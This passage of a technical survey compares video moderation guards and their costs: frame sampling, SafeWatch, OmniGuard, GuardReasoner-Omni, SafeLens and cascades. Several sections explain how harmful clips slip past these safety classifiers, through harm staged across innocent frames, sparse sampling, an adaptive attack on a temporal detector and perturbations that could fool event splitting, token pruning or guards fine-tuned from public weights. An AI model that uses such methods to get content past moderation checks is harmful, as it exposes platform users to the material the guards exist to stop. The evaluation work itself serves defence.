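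They tested this on clips that LTX-Video, an open text-to-video model, generated from 123 descriptions. The descriptions came from two categories of a safety benchmark, both designed around harm that emerges over time. Their guard sampled eight of each clip's 97 frames, classified them with an image model called Q16, and used the any-frame rule. A video-language model judged whether each clip was harmful from the same eight frames, shown in order.

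In one category, the harmful action breaks down into innocent-looking stages. With the benchmark's original wording, 32.7% of the descriptions in this category produced a harmful clip that passed the guard in at least one of four attempts. This figure is imprecise because Cao and colleagues set Q16's threshold using only 30 safe clips, and resampling those clips gave results between 27% and 62%. The same test found no such clips in the other category, where the danger depends on context.

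Across all the wordings Cao and colleagues tried, 107 harmful clips passed the guard. When they ran Q16 on every frame, it flagged an unsampled frame in 35 of those clips, about a third, and nothing in the other 72. Weaknesses in Q16 may explain some of those 72, since a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, flagged 7 of a sample of 29 such clips (24.1%) when it received their frames one at a time.

Cao and colleagues also recruited 110 people to rate 61 harmful clips that had passed the guard and 64 safe ones. Each person saw the clips in only one form. A harm rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block:

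| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Safe clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Reversing a clip keeps its motion smooth, so jerky playback cannot explain why people blocked so few of the reversed clips. The most important result for the design of a guard is that, in this test, judging frames separately lost much more information than reducing the video to eight frames. People who saw eight frames together found most of what people found in the full video. For clips in which every frame had passed Q16, people blocked single frames 5.4% of the time, hardly more than for safe clips.

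A guard that sees the whole clip can still miss harm if it ignores the order of the frames. X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a piece of text, gave 168 real action clips an average similarity of 0.2429, and 0.2430 after their frames were shuffled. A detector that used frame order could distinguish harmful clips from their shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for checking frames separately. The 0.74 is probably too high, because the detector used the same judge that had selected the clips. An attack designed to evade the detector reduced its AUC to 0.52 by moving the harm into individual frames, where the image classifier could find some of it. Against the detector and the classifier together, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time.

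These clips are synthetic, and the benchmark's designers chose the categories because their harm unfolds over time, so the results do not measure how common such harm is in ordinary uploads.

Sound causes a similar problem, because a speaker can call for violence in front of a plain wall. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) found many videos with harmless pictures and hateful audio in the HateMM dataset. On this dataset, a detector that used only text reached an F1 score of 0.786, one that used audio and pictures reached 0.803, and one that used all three reached 0.848. *CLARA* (2026) describes a newer detector that likewise did worse when any one of the three was removed, and worst without text. It also lost accuracy when its developers replaced the component that models how a video develops with an average over clips.

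Sampling a few frames can still work well on short videos if one model receives them together, along with the caption and transcript. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels with native speakers' labels on 300 French, Italian and Swedish TikTok videos. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.42 when the model received eight frames with the caption and transcript, 0.38 when it received the full video, and 0.17 when it received only the caption and transcript.

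The difference between 0.42 and 0.38 is small for 300 videos, and neither figure shows strong agreement. Gemini also samples uploaded video, so the comparison is between two sampling rates as well as two kinds of input. On a larger set, the share of videos Gemini labeled harmful was 3 to 12 percentage points higher with full uploads, depending on the country and the age of the test account. Saffari and Pierri had no human labels for that set, so they could not tell which verdicts were right.

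### What companies say they scan

Moderation services openly describe scanning frames. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* explains that its detector evaluates adult content frame by frame and ignores the audio. AWS's *GetContentModeration* lets customers receive labels for individual moments or combine them over time. These are the documented settings:

| Service | Frames checked | Result |
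|---|---|---|
| Stream | One per second by default, fewer in longer videos | Strictest verdict across frames and, if enabled, on-screen text and speech |
| AWS | Two per second | Labels with confidence scores and timestamps |
| Google Cloud | About one per second in the sample output | Likelihood of adult content in each frame |
| Hive | One per second by default for livestreams | Combined frame results with timestamps |

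At these rates, few harmful segments longer than a second would fall between frames, but limits on frame count or video length can leave much larger gaps. Moderation API, another service, samples once per second but by default analyses at most ten evenly spaced frames per video, a cap customers can change. In a ten-minute video, the default gives one frame per minute, so the guard would miss a randomly placed ten-second segment about 83% of the time. Stream does not moderate videos longer than five minutes or larger than 100 MB, so an operator who accepts them needs another check.

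AWS also describes a workflow in which a model first checks the whole video and its lyrics against content rules. The system extracts frames only if the result exceeds set thresholds, taking one per second to locate the problem.

Companies that generate video use similar checks on their output. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a safety system that scanned frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and included a reasoning model trained to apply the content policies. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also mentions checks across multiple frames and transcripts. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026. Microsoft's *Sora 2 now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes an output filter that analyses frames and audio.

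OpenAI tested its system on videos generated from thousands of adversarial prompts. The share of unsafe videos it blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The share of harmless videos it wrongly blocked ranged from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm. These figures cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the frame scans contributed. OpenAI did not publish the sampling rate, the rule for combining frames, or separate results for harm that depends on the order of frames.

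## Guard models trained on video

A guard model trained on video receives the sampled frames together and in order. A guard that scores frames separately cannot connect a hand above a glass in one frame with a person drinking from it in a later one. The video guard can also take the operator's rules as text, and it returns the categories that the video violates, with written reasons. SafeWatch (December 2024) was an early example, followed by OmniGuard (December 2025) and GuardReasoner-Omni (February 2026).

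### A written policy in place of fixed labels

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of categories, and an operator who wants to change what counts as "sexual content" has to collect new labels and retrain it. Chen and colleagues instead made the rules part of SafeWatch's input:

(c₁, …, cₙ, explanation) = G(π₁, …, πₙ, q, S(v)),

where G is the guard, π₁ to πₙ are the policies, q is the instruction and S(v) is the set of frames sampled from video v. The flag cᵢ is 1 if the video breaks policy i and 0 otherwise, so one video can break several policies. The policy on sexual content, for example, blocks pornography but allows breastfeeding, art, dancing and gymnastics. SafeWatch first describes the video, then lists the flags, then explains each violation. A moderator can compare the description with the footage, although a plausible explanation does not prove that the verdict is right.

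Including policy definitions in training improved accuracy substantially. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2-8B with and without the definitions, and accuracy was 62% with them and 52.3% without. On policies that were absent from training, accuracy was 67.8% with the definitions and 49% without.

### How SafeWatch processes a video

Harmful behaviour usually lasts for a whole event, such as a fight or a theft, so SafeWatch splits the video into events and takes one frame from each. A small network finds the boundaries between events. To label data for this network, Chen and colleagues ran AutoShot, an existing detector of camera cuts, on 742 videos. Reviewers then corrected the results, mostly by merging shots that belonged to the same event. On the 74 videos held out for testing, the network reached an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 87.8% for AutoShot.

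The videos in the main test set last 61 seconds on average and contain 7.4 events, so SafeWatch takes about one frame every eight seconds. If the network detects a two-second event, that event gets its own frame, whereas evenly spaced sampling at the same rate would often miss it. But one frame cannot show how an event unfolds. If the network treated the whole drink-spiking scene as one event, the guard would receive a frame showing the hand or the drinking, but not both.

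SafeWatch's next step reduces the effect of policy order. When a language model processes a long list of policies, a policy's position affects its attention score, which determines how strongly it influences the result. In InternVL2-8B, the correlation between position and attention was −0.90, so earlier policies received much more attention. SafeWatch processes each policy as a separate block that can draw on the video and the instruction but not on the other policies, and it gives all blocks the same position numbers. This reduced the correlation with position to −0.09. The correlation between attention and the policy that the video violated rose from 0.01 to 0.73.

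Separate blocks also reduce computation. Six policies of 200 tokens each require up to 1.44 million token comparisons when processed as one text, but 240,000 when processed as six blocks. The computation needed for the whole input fell by less than 1%, probably because the video accounts for most of it. The main benefit was higher accuracy, which was 72.6% with the blocks and 65.2% without.

SafeWatch then discards visual tokens that have little to do with the policies. The relevance of visual token j to policy i is

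rᵢⱼ = QᵢKⱼ / Σₖ QₖKⱼ,

where QᵢKⱼ is the attention score between the two, and the sum covers all the policies. If a token scores 6, 3 and 1 for three policies, its relevance to them is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SafeWatch keeps the most relevant tokens for each policy. InternVL2 turns each frame into 256 tokens, so seven frames give 1,792, and removing 90% leaves about 180.

Removing up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Beyond that, accuracy fell quickly, to 65.3% with 95% removed and 55.9% with 99% removed. A version without the pruning step reached only 69.9%, so discarding irrelevant tokens may improve accuracy. But pruning saved little time. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video, compared with 4.2 seconds without pruning and 3.8 seconds with 95% of tokens removed. The model has to process every token once before it can rank them, so pruning speeds up only the writing of the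 answer.

### Machine labels and three training stages

Chen and colleagues' dataset, SafeWatch-Bench, contains two million real and AI-generated videos. Its six categories are sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism. Labelling so many videos by hand would have been impractical, so they used six models that accept images or video to label them. For each event, one model proposes a label and an explanation, and the others generate arguments for or against the proposal. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, then checks whether a majority agrees. If not, the stronger model revises the proposal and the process repeats.

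The labels for earlier events become part of the input for later ones. In one surveillance clip, people walk through an alley and a man glances around. The models labelled both events as safe. The man then pulls at a locked bicycle and drags it away, which the models labelled as theft.

Human reviewers checked a sample from each batch of 64 videos. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches (13.8%) the first time, and discarded 106 of those after a second attempt at labelling. The remaining batches contain about 200,000 videos, a tenth of the full dataset. All the training and test videos come from these batches, but reviewers checked only some of these videos individually.

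Training had three stages:

| Stage | Data | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 29.1% |
| General training, without pruning | 80,000 videos for moderation and 30,000 ordinary ones | 63.9% |
| Training with pruning | 199,000 videos for moderation | 67.3% |
| Preference training | 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers | 72.6% |

The first training stage includes captioning and general questions to preserve the model's broader understanding of video. The second stage lets the model adjust to pruning. Without this stage, it sometimes repeated itself. In the third stage, the model learns to prefer better answers over worse ones. The worse answers included vague or overlong explanations and the model's own mistakes, including false alarms.

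Most of the improvement came from the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, without separate policy blocks or pruning, raised accuracy from 29.1% to 62%. SafeWatch's design and the rest of its training added another 10.6 points.

### What the 72.6% means

The headline comparison uses 830 real videos. The last column comes from a separate test in which each model gave only a verdict and a list of categories:

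| Model | Accuracy, full answer | F1, full answer | Accuracy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 29.1% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 24.6% | 28.0% | 45.8% |

SafeWatch's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 29 points to 9 when the models give only labels, and its lead on F1 is 10 points. Much of the 29-point gap therefore seems to come from the answer format and how Chen and colleagues scored it, rather than from GPT-4o failing to recognise harm.

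The competing models are all from 2024 and are now well out of date. Chen and colleagues reported a score of 72% for SafeWatch on the AI-generated test videos. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), which used a different scoring method, reports 59.5% for SafeWatch on those videos, about the same as GPT-5.4.

Llama Guard 3 Vision was also tested outside its intended use, because Meta built it to moderate conversations about images. Chen and colleagues ran it on evenly spaced frames with the any-frame rule. Its score is close to that of a guard that never flags anything. Each category contains four or five types of harmful video and one type of safe video. The published scores suggest that each type counts equally, so a guard that never flags anything would get 16.7% or 20% in each category, and 18.3% overall. Llama Guard 3 Vision got exactly these scores when Chen and colleagues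 reordered and reworded the policies. With the original wording, it scored 66.8% on sexual content and between 12% and 20% on everything else.

The average is a poor measure of false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a guard that gave every video, even the safe ones, the harmful label for its category would score about 82%.

SafeWatch also had an advantage because the same process produced the labels for training and testing. Its base model, InternVL2-8B, was one of the six models that generated the labels. The test therefore partly measures how well SafeWatch reproduces the labelling process, including its mistakes. Nahin and colleagues found several wrong labels when they reviewed random videos from the dataset.

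Misinformation scores depend heavily on how the policy defines the category. SafeWatch scored 67.4% and GPT-4o 14.4% under a policy that covers altered or AI-generated videos as well as false claims. In one example, SafeWatch flagged a video about UFO sightings on the grounds that credible evidence did not support it. The guard could not check the evidence and could judge only from the footage and on-screen text. Another platform might classify the same video as entertainment.

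### Safe videos and unfamiliar policies

Chen and colleagues deliberately included safe videos that look harmful, such as people dancing in revealing clothes, but did not report a false-positive rate. Their published accuracy, precision and recall on six other datasets closely fit these counts:

| Dataset | Content | Safe videos | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD | Pornography | 14 | 5 (36%) |
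| XD-Violence | Violence | 29 | 1 (3%) |
| UCF-Crime | Crime | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| FakeSV | Fake news in short videos | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| FVC | Debunked and genuine videos | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| MoB | Videos unsuitable for children | 73 | 13 (18%) |

The samples are small, but SafeWatch was clearly much better at recognising harmless street scenes than genuine news footage. Its 79.8% accuracy on FVC looks good only because more than three-quarters of the videos were fake. The first five datasets are a weak test of how SafeWatch handles unfamiliar footage, because they, or collections closely related to them, also supplied videos for SafeWatch-Bench.

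The children's videos are a better test because SafeWatch was not trained on their policy. It classified 81.8% of them correctly, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. It also scored higher on two other new policies, with 87.8% against 85.6% for firearms and 78.5% against 67.3% for road accidents. However, the figures reported for these two policies are inconsistent. For accidents, a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.6% would mean an accuracy of at least 94.6%, unless Chen and colleagues defined accuracy differently there.

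A guard that follows a written policy should also change its verdict when the policy changes. Chen and colleagues tested this by declaring one type of harmful video in each category acceptable, and SafeWatch's accuracy fell to 64.5%. It would have fallen to about 64% if SafeWatch had ignored the exceptions and been equally accurate on every type, so the result is no evidence that SafeWatch followed them. Accuracy also fell to 64.7% when Chen and colleagues reordered and reworded the policies without changing their meaning. The new wording was probably the main cause, since SafeWatch's design makes it largely insensitive to order.

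Image guards have a similar problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests guards on the same image under different rules, found that existing models often recognise risky content but do not reliably apply a changed policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a training method that made a model more reliable across policies. The method first teaches the model to understand unsafe content and only then to judge it against a policy.

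### OmniGuard: learning from explanations

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents guards with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained to handle text, images, video and audio. The dataset has more than 210,000 examples, including about 60,000 videos. Around 85% of the videos are AI-generated clips from the SafeSora collection.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model than OmniGuard, received each video with its ground-truth label and wrote an explanation for that label. OmniGuard then learned to produce the label, the categories and the explanation. Because the larger model was given the label, it could write a convincing justification even if the label was wrong.

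The video tests asked only whether each clip was safe or unsafe, so the accuracy figures are not comparable with SafeWatch's 72.6%:

| Model | SafeWatch-Bench, F1 | SafeWatch-Bench, accuracy | SafeSora, F1 | SafeSora, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 90.9% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 77.5% | 49.9% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% | 71.8% | 65.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniGuard's base | 68.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 71.3% |

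F1 is more informative than accuracy on SafeSora because most of the clips are safe. One model detected almost none of the harmful clips and scored 4.5% on F1, yet its accuracy was 75.1%. SafeWatch-Bench is the harder test for OmniGuard because OmniGuard's developers didn't have access to the benchmark's training videos, though they trained it on some of the same underlying collections. Zhu, Wen and colleagues did not compare OmniGuard with SafeWatch itself.

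The explanations helped only slightly on video alone, raising the average F1 from 79.8% with labels alone to 81.4%. They helped more when the guard had to combine footage with a question. On Video-SafetyBench, where the harm depends on both, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the base model, while adding explanations made it more accurate.

Much of what OmniGuard learned about harm from text, images and audio carried over to video. When trained on only those three media, it had an F1 of 76.6% on video, compared with 78.9% for versions whose training included video.

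### GuardReasoner-Omni: a reward for short, correct reasoning

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that also handles text, images, video and audio. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its training set has 181,000 examples, with videos from SafeWatch-Bench, UCF-Crime, XD-Violence, SafeSora and two other collections. During training, the guard received one frame per second, up to 128 frames.

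As with OmniGuard, larger models were given the correct labels and wrote the reasoning. A judge model then checked the reasoning for logical gaps and missed harms, and the original model revised it. The developers discarded examples that still failed their checks after three attempts.

In the first training stage, GuardReasoner-Omni learned to imitate this reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to the same example and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The developers kept only examples on which some of the model's eight sample answers were right and others wrong, because the model would have learned little from comparing answers that were all right or all wrong.

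Each example asks for two verdicts, one on the user's request and one on the assistant's reply. The reward for an answer in the correct format is

R = A − P,

where A is 0.5 for each correct verdict. The length penalty P is zero unless both verdicts are correct. If they are, then

P = 0.4 tanh(max(0, L − 250)/250),

where L is the length in tokens and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A fully correct answer of 250 tokens earns 1, and one of 500 tokens earns about 0.70. However long it gets, a fully correct answer still earns at least 0.6, more than the 0.5 for one correct verdict. The model therefore has no reason to give up accuracy for brevity.

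For the 7-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning with a length penalty reduced the average answer from 280 tokens to 177. The F1 score for harmful requests, averaged over all media, rose from 85.4% to 86.4%. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning gave 86.1% but did not shorten the answers.

On video, the developers compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a related guard for images. They ran the image guard on 16 evenly spaced frames, again with the any-frame rule:

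| Dataset | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, F1 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| XD-Violence | 95.9% | 86.3% |
| FVC | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| SafeSora | 57.9% | 43.2% |
| VA-SafetyBench | 91.4% | 79.5% |

These results could reflect a benefit from processing frames together, but they could also reflect differences in training data. GuardReasoner-Omni trained on videos from UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and SafeSora, while the image guard had no training on video. GuardReasoner-Omni's advantage was only 6.4 points on FVC, which was not among its listed training sources.

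GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy was slightly higher than SafeWatch's published accuracy on XD-Violence (94.9% vs. 93.8%) but lower on UCF-Crime (89.7% vs. 96.4%) and FVC (57.4% vs. 79.8%). The comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples of each dataset. For example, GuardReasoner-Omni's FVC test had 279 videos, and SafeWatch's had about 99.

GuardReasoner-Omni also works without a written policy. Its standard instructions are only to judge whether the request and the reply are harmful, so it relies on what it learned about harm from the labels in its training data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies differ between platforms and cultures, and leave adapting the model to them for future work.

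### Guards under perturbation

SafeWatch, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni do not report tests on perturbed video, so their scores describe how the guards handle ordinary footage, not footage altered to deceive them. Attacks on image guards suggest that this difference matters. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that alters harmless images so that guards block them. It succeeded 78% to 84% of the time even when the attacker did not know what question would accompany the image.

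That attack causes false alarms, whereas someone uploading harmful footage wants the guard to miss it. SafeWatch's efficiency measures might make the guard easier to evade. A perturbation could cause the network that divides the video into events to merge a short assault with the harmless scene before it, and the single frame taken from that event might then show nothing wrong. It could also lower the relevance scores of the patches that show the assault, causing SafeWatch to discard them. But pruning might also remove some of the perturbation, and only an adaptive attack would show which effect is stronger.

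A guard model's written reasoning offers little protection if its visual encoder misrepresents the scene. The guard would apply valid reasoning to incorrect content and produce a convincing explanation of why the video is safe.

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni have another potential weakness because both were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Omni models, whose weights are public. An attacker could compute a perturbation on the public model, as in the TVA attack, and try it on either guard. Fine-tuning may have changed the guards enough to weaken such an attack, but their accuracy on clean videos cannot show whether it has.

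## The cost of scanning long videos

A guard that checks one frame per second will rarely miss a ten-second segment, but in a long video it has to process a very large number of visual tokens. When an operator rents a model and pays by the token, one check costs

cost = a(Trk + p) + bm,

where T is the length of the video in seconds, r the number of frames sampled per second and k the number of tokens per frame. The policy and instructions take p tokens, the answer takes m, and a and b are the prices of an input token and an output token.

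### One hour of video

InternVL2, the model SafeWatch is built on, turns each frame into 256 tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* gives a similar figure of 258 tokens per second of video, sampled at one frame per second. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, an hour of video produces 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 visual tokens, while a sample of 32 frames produces 8,192.

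The table adds 1,200 tokens for the policy and 200 for the answer. Prices are per million tokens, and batch prices are for customers who can wait for their results:

| Model | Input price | Output price | One frame per second | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $3.70 | $0.042 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $1.39 | $0.016 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, batch | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.69 | $0.008 |
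| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $0.28 | $0.003 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, batch | $0.15 | $1.25 | $0.14 | $0.002 |

The Hydrogen prices come from TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). The Carbon prices, which took effect on 1 December, come from EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). The Flash-Lite prices come from Google's price list as of August 2026.

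Hydrogen accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. The hour of video therefore fits, even with another 90,000 tokens for its sound, but it would not fit at two frames per second.

The length of the answer affects the cost mainly when the input is short. Google charges for a model's reasoning as output, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add $0.0375 to a Hydrogen check. That would more than triple the cost of checking 32 frames but add less than 3% to the cost of checking the full hour.

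### A whole platform

*Filter-And-Refine*, a TikTok paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), puts uploads to high-traffic platforms at hundreds of millions of videos a day. For a platform that receives 100 million 30-second videos a day, scanning one frame per second with Hydrogen would cost about 1.5 cents per video, or $1.5 million a day and $540 million a year. Flash-Lite at its batch price would cost about $58 million a year.

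If 1% of the uploads lasted an hour, checking them with Hydrogen would cost about $1.4 million a day, nearly as much as checking the 99 million shorter ones.

*UNIVID* (2026), which describes a moderation system in use on a short-video platform, calls commercial models too expensive for checking all traffic in real time. The system's developers trained their own model to write captions that highlight possible violations. They report that, compared with an earlier system, 42.7% fewer violations got through and wrongful enforcement fell by 37%.

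### Why computation can grow faster than length

A language model compares each token with the ones before it, a step called attention. Twice as many tokens therefore need about four times as many comparisons. In a standard design, the number of arithmetic operations in one layer is roughly

24nd² + 2n²d,

where n is the number of tokens and d the length of the vector that represents each one. The first term covers the work on each token separately, and the second covers the comparisons.

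The two terms are equal when n = 12d. If d is 4,096, that happens at 49,152 tokens, or 192 frames of 256 tokens each. At one frame per second, comparisons take more than half the computation once a video is longer than about three minutes. For the full hour, they take about 19 times as much computation as everything else in the layer. The hour has 112.5 times as many visual tokens as the 32-frame sample but needs about 1,900 times as much computation. Some newer models limit which tokens they compare, so their computation grows more slowly.

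An operator who runs the model pays for this growth directly, while a customer who pays by the token may not notice it. Google charges a flat price per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 200,000 input tokens and doubles it for longer prompts. An hour of video would cost $3.69 in one prompt and $1.86 in five 12-minute prompts. But splitting the video would prevent the guard from connecting events in different parts.

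### Ways to save

An operator can sample fewer frames, use fewer tokens for each one, or choose a cheaper model. The savings multiply, as the same one-hour video shows:

| Change | Visual tokens | Cost | What the guard may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Hydrogen, one frame per second) | 921,600 | $1.39 | |
| One frame every ten seconds | 92,160 | $0.14 | Segments shorter than ten seconds |
| 64 tokens per frame | 230,400 | $0.35 | Small objects and faint details |
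| Flash-Lite instead of Hydrogen | 921,600 | $0.28 | Cases that need a stronger model |
| All three changes | 23,040 | $0.008 | All of the above |

Evenly spaced frames are often redundant. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) first sampled one frame per second, but the frames were so repetitive that they switched to a tool that detects shot changes. SafeWatch likewise takes one frame per event. Sampling this way reduces the number of frames to process most when the footage is static.

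Reducing the number of tokens saves the most time when it happens before the language model processes them. SafeWatch saved little time because it prunes tokens later.

Levi and colleagues also found that cheaper models can be just as accurate. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.88 and cost $25 for the whole test, while the larger GPT-4o scored 0.87 and cost $419. Llama 3.2 Vision, a small open model with 11 billion parameters, cost more than either, at $459 on a rented machine, and scored 0.86.

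Processing the images accounted for most of the cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 with video and 0.86 with only the text and transcript, but the text and transcript made up $1.66 of its $56 total. These totals do not appear to include the cost of producing the transcripts.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs a cheap check on every video and an expensive one only on uncertain or suspicious cases. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the videos, the average cost per video is

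E[cost] = c₁ + qc₂.

The cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on every video when q, the fraction of videos sent to the second stage, is less than 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per video of the first and second stages. Suppose the first stage runs Flash-Lite on 32 frames of an hour-long video for $0.003, and the second runs Hydrogen on the full hour for $1.39. If 5% of videos go on to the second stage, the average cost is about $0.07 per video, a nineteenth of the cost of running Hydrogen on all of them.

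The formula does not account for mistakes. This first stage samples frames so far apart that it would miss most ten-second segments, and the second stage would never receive those videos. A first stage also has to detect the relevant kind of threat. PAT is fast enough to serve as one, but it detects only perturbations.

### SafeLens

SafeLens is a cascade built around Qwen3-VL-2B, a small video-language model. The model first processes the sampled frames and the policy without generating text. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, then gives a probability for each of seven classes, one safe and six harmful. SafeLens returns the most probable class if its probability is at least 0.9.

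Otherwise, a second model captions every frame. SafeLens adds the captions and the probe's probabilities to the prompt, and Qwen3-VL-2B writes out its reasoning and a verdict. Processing the video and running the probe takes about 0.04 seconds, and captioning takes 0.55 seconds. Writing the answer takes 4.45 seconds because the model generates it one token at a time.

Nahin and colleagues measured an average of 1.76 seconds per video for the cascade and 5.02 seconds for the slow stage alone. They did not state what share of the test videos reached the slow stage, but the cost formula gives it:

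0.04 + q × 5.00 = 1.76, so q ≈ 0.34.

About a third of the videos therefore needed the slow stage. On a separate validation set, the probe passed on 32.6% at the same threshold, which agrees well. The formula also predicts the running times on that set:

| Threshold | Videos the probe decides | Accuracy on those videos | Predicted time | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% | 0.41 s | 0.41 s |
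| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% | 0.74 s | |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% | 1.06 s | |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% | 1.67 s | 1.7 s |

The cascade reduces running time much more than it reduces computation. At a threshold of 0.6, it was more than ten times as fast as the slow stage but needed only 37% fewer arithmetic operations, because most of the arithmetic goes into processing the video and policy, which both stages must do. Generating text takes a long time for a single video, but a busy operator can generate answers for many videos at once, so the cascade may save that operator less than the difference in running time implies.

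The times are also weak evidence about long videos, because the test clips averaged six seconds and SafeLens takes at most 20 frames from any video. For an hour-long video, that would be one frame every three minutes. At one frame per second, the first stage would have to process all 921,600 visual tokens itself, which would take a lot of compute.

### How accurate SafeLens is

The main test used 535 AI-generated clips from SafeWatch-Bench. Average accuracy gives equal weight to the seven classes:

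| Model | Average accuracy | Misinformation recognised | Safe clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, both stages | 76.7% | 76.4% | 20.5% |
| SafeLens, slow stage alone | 76.7% | 77.8% | 21.6% |
| SafeLens, probe alone | 73.1% | 52.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.6% | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 62.9% | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
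| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 25.3% | 11.5% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

The cascade matched the slow stage's accuracy in about a third of the time. But the probe alone was only 3.6 points less accurate, took 0.04 seconds, and wrongly flagged far fewer safe clips. On the validation set, the probe's accuracy was 82% and the slow stage's was 81.9%.

The false alarms would be a serious problem on a real platform, where most uploads are safe. If 99 million of 100 million daily uploads were safe, a 20.5% error rate would wrongly flag about 20 million of them a day, and GPT-5.4's rate would wrongly flag about 9 million. Average accuracy understates this problem because safe clips are only one of the seven classes.

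Misinformation accounts for about half of SafeLens's 17.6-point lead over GPT-5.4. SafeLens was trained on examples labelled under SafeWatch's broad definition of misinformation, while GPT-5.4 received only the written rules. GPT-5.4 did better than SafeLens on violence, sexual content and safe clips.

SafeWatch's 59.5% is well below the 72% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Nahin and colleagues point to a difference in scoring. They moved the safe videos out of the harmful categories and into a separate class, so a guard no longer gains points in a category such as violence by recognising harmless footage.

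That change seems to explain only a small part of the gap. In the new test, SafeWatch correctly classified 54.3% of harmful clips, averaged over the six categories, and 90.8% of safe ones. If safe videos made up a fifth of each category, as in the original scoring, its accuracy would be about 62%. The remaining ten points probably come from other differences, such as the clips chosen, the frames sampled or the answer format.

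### Training on 2.4% of the data

Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on 48,337 videos, or 2.4% of SafeWatch's two million. To choose them, they estimated how each training video affected the model's errors on the validation set. The estimate is the product of two gradients:

I(i, j) = ∇ℓ(i) · ∇ℓ(j),

where ℓ is the model's loss, i a training video and j a validation video. A positive value means that training on i should also reduce the error on j. They kept a video if its average effect was positive on validation videos of the same class and not negative on the whole set. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, then wrote the reasoning from which the slow stage learned.

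The selection raised accuracy on the test clips from 73.9% to 76.7%. Keeping 2.4% of SafeWatch's data was less drastic than it sounds, because only 6.5% was public and Nahin and colleagues kept roughly 37% of that. SafeLens needed about a quarter as many videos as SafeWatch, which used about 199,000 in its main moderation training.

### A cascade at TikTok

Wang and colleagues deployed a cascade on live traffic. Its first stage, the router, compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and passes on only those that are similar. Staff can add examples to the bank without retraining the router. The second stage is a version of the LLaVA model with 7 billion language-model parameters. It answers with a single token, yes or no, and the system converts the model's scores for the two words into a probability:

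P(yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n),

where y and n are the scores. A one-token answer avoids most of the writing time that slows down SafeLens's second stage.

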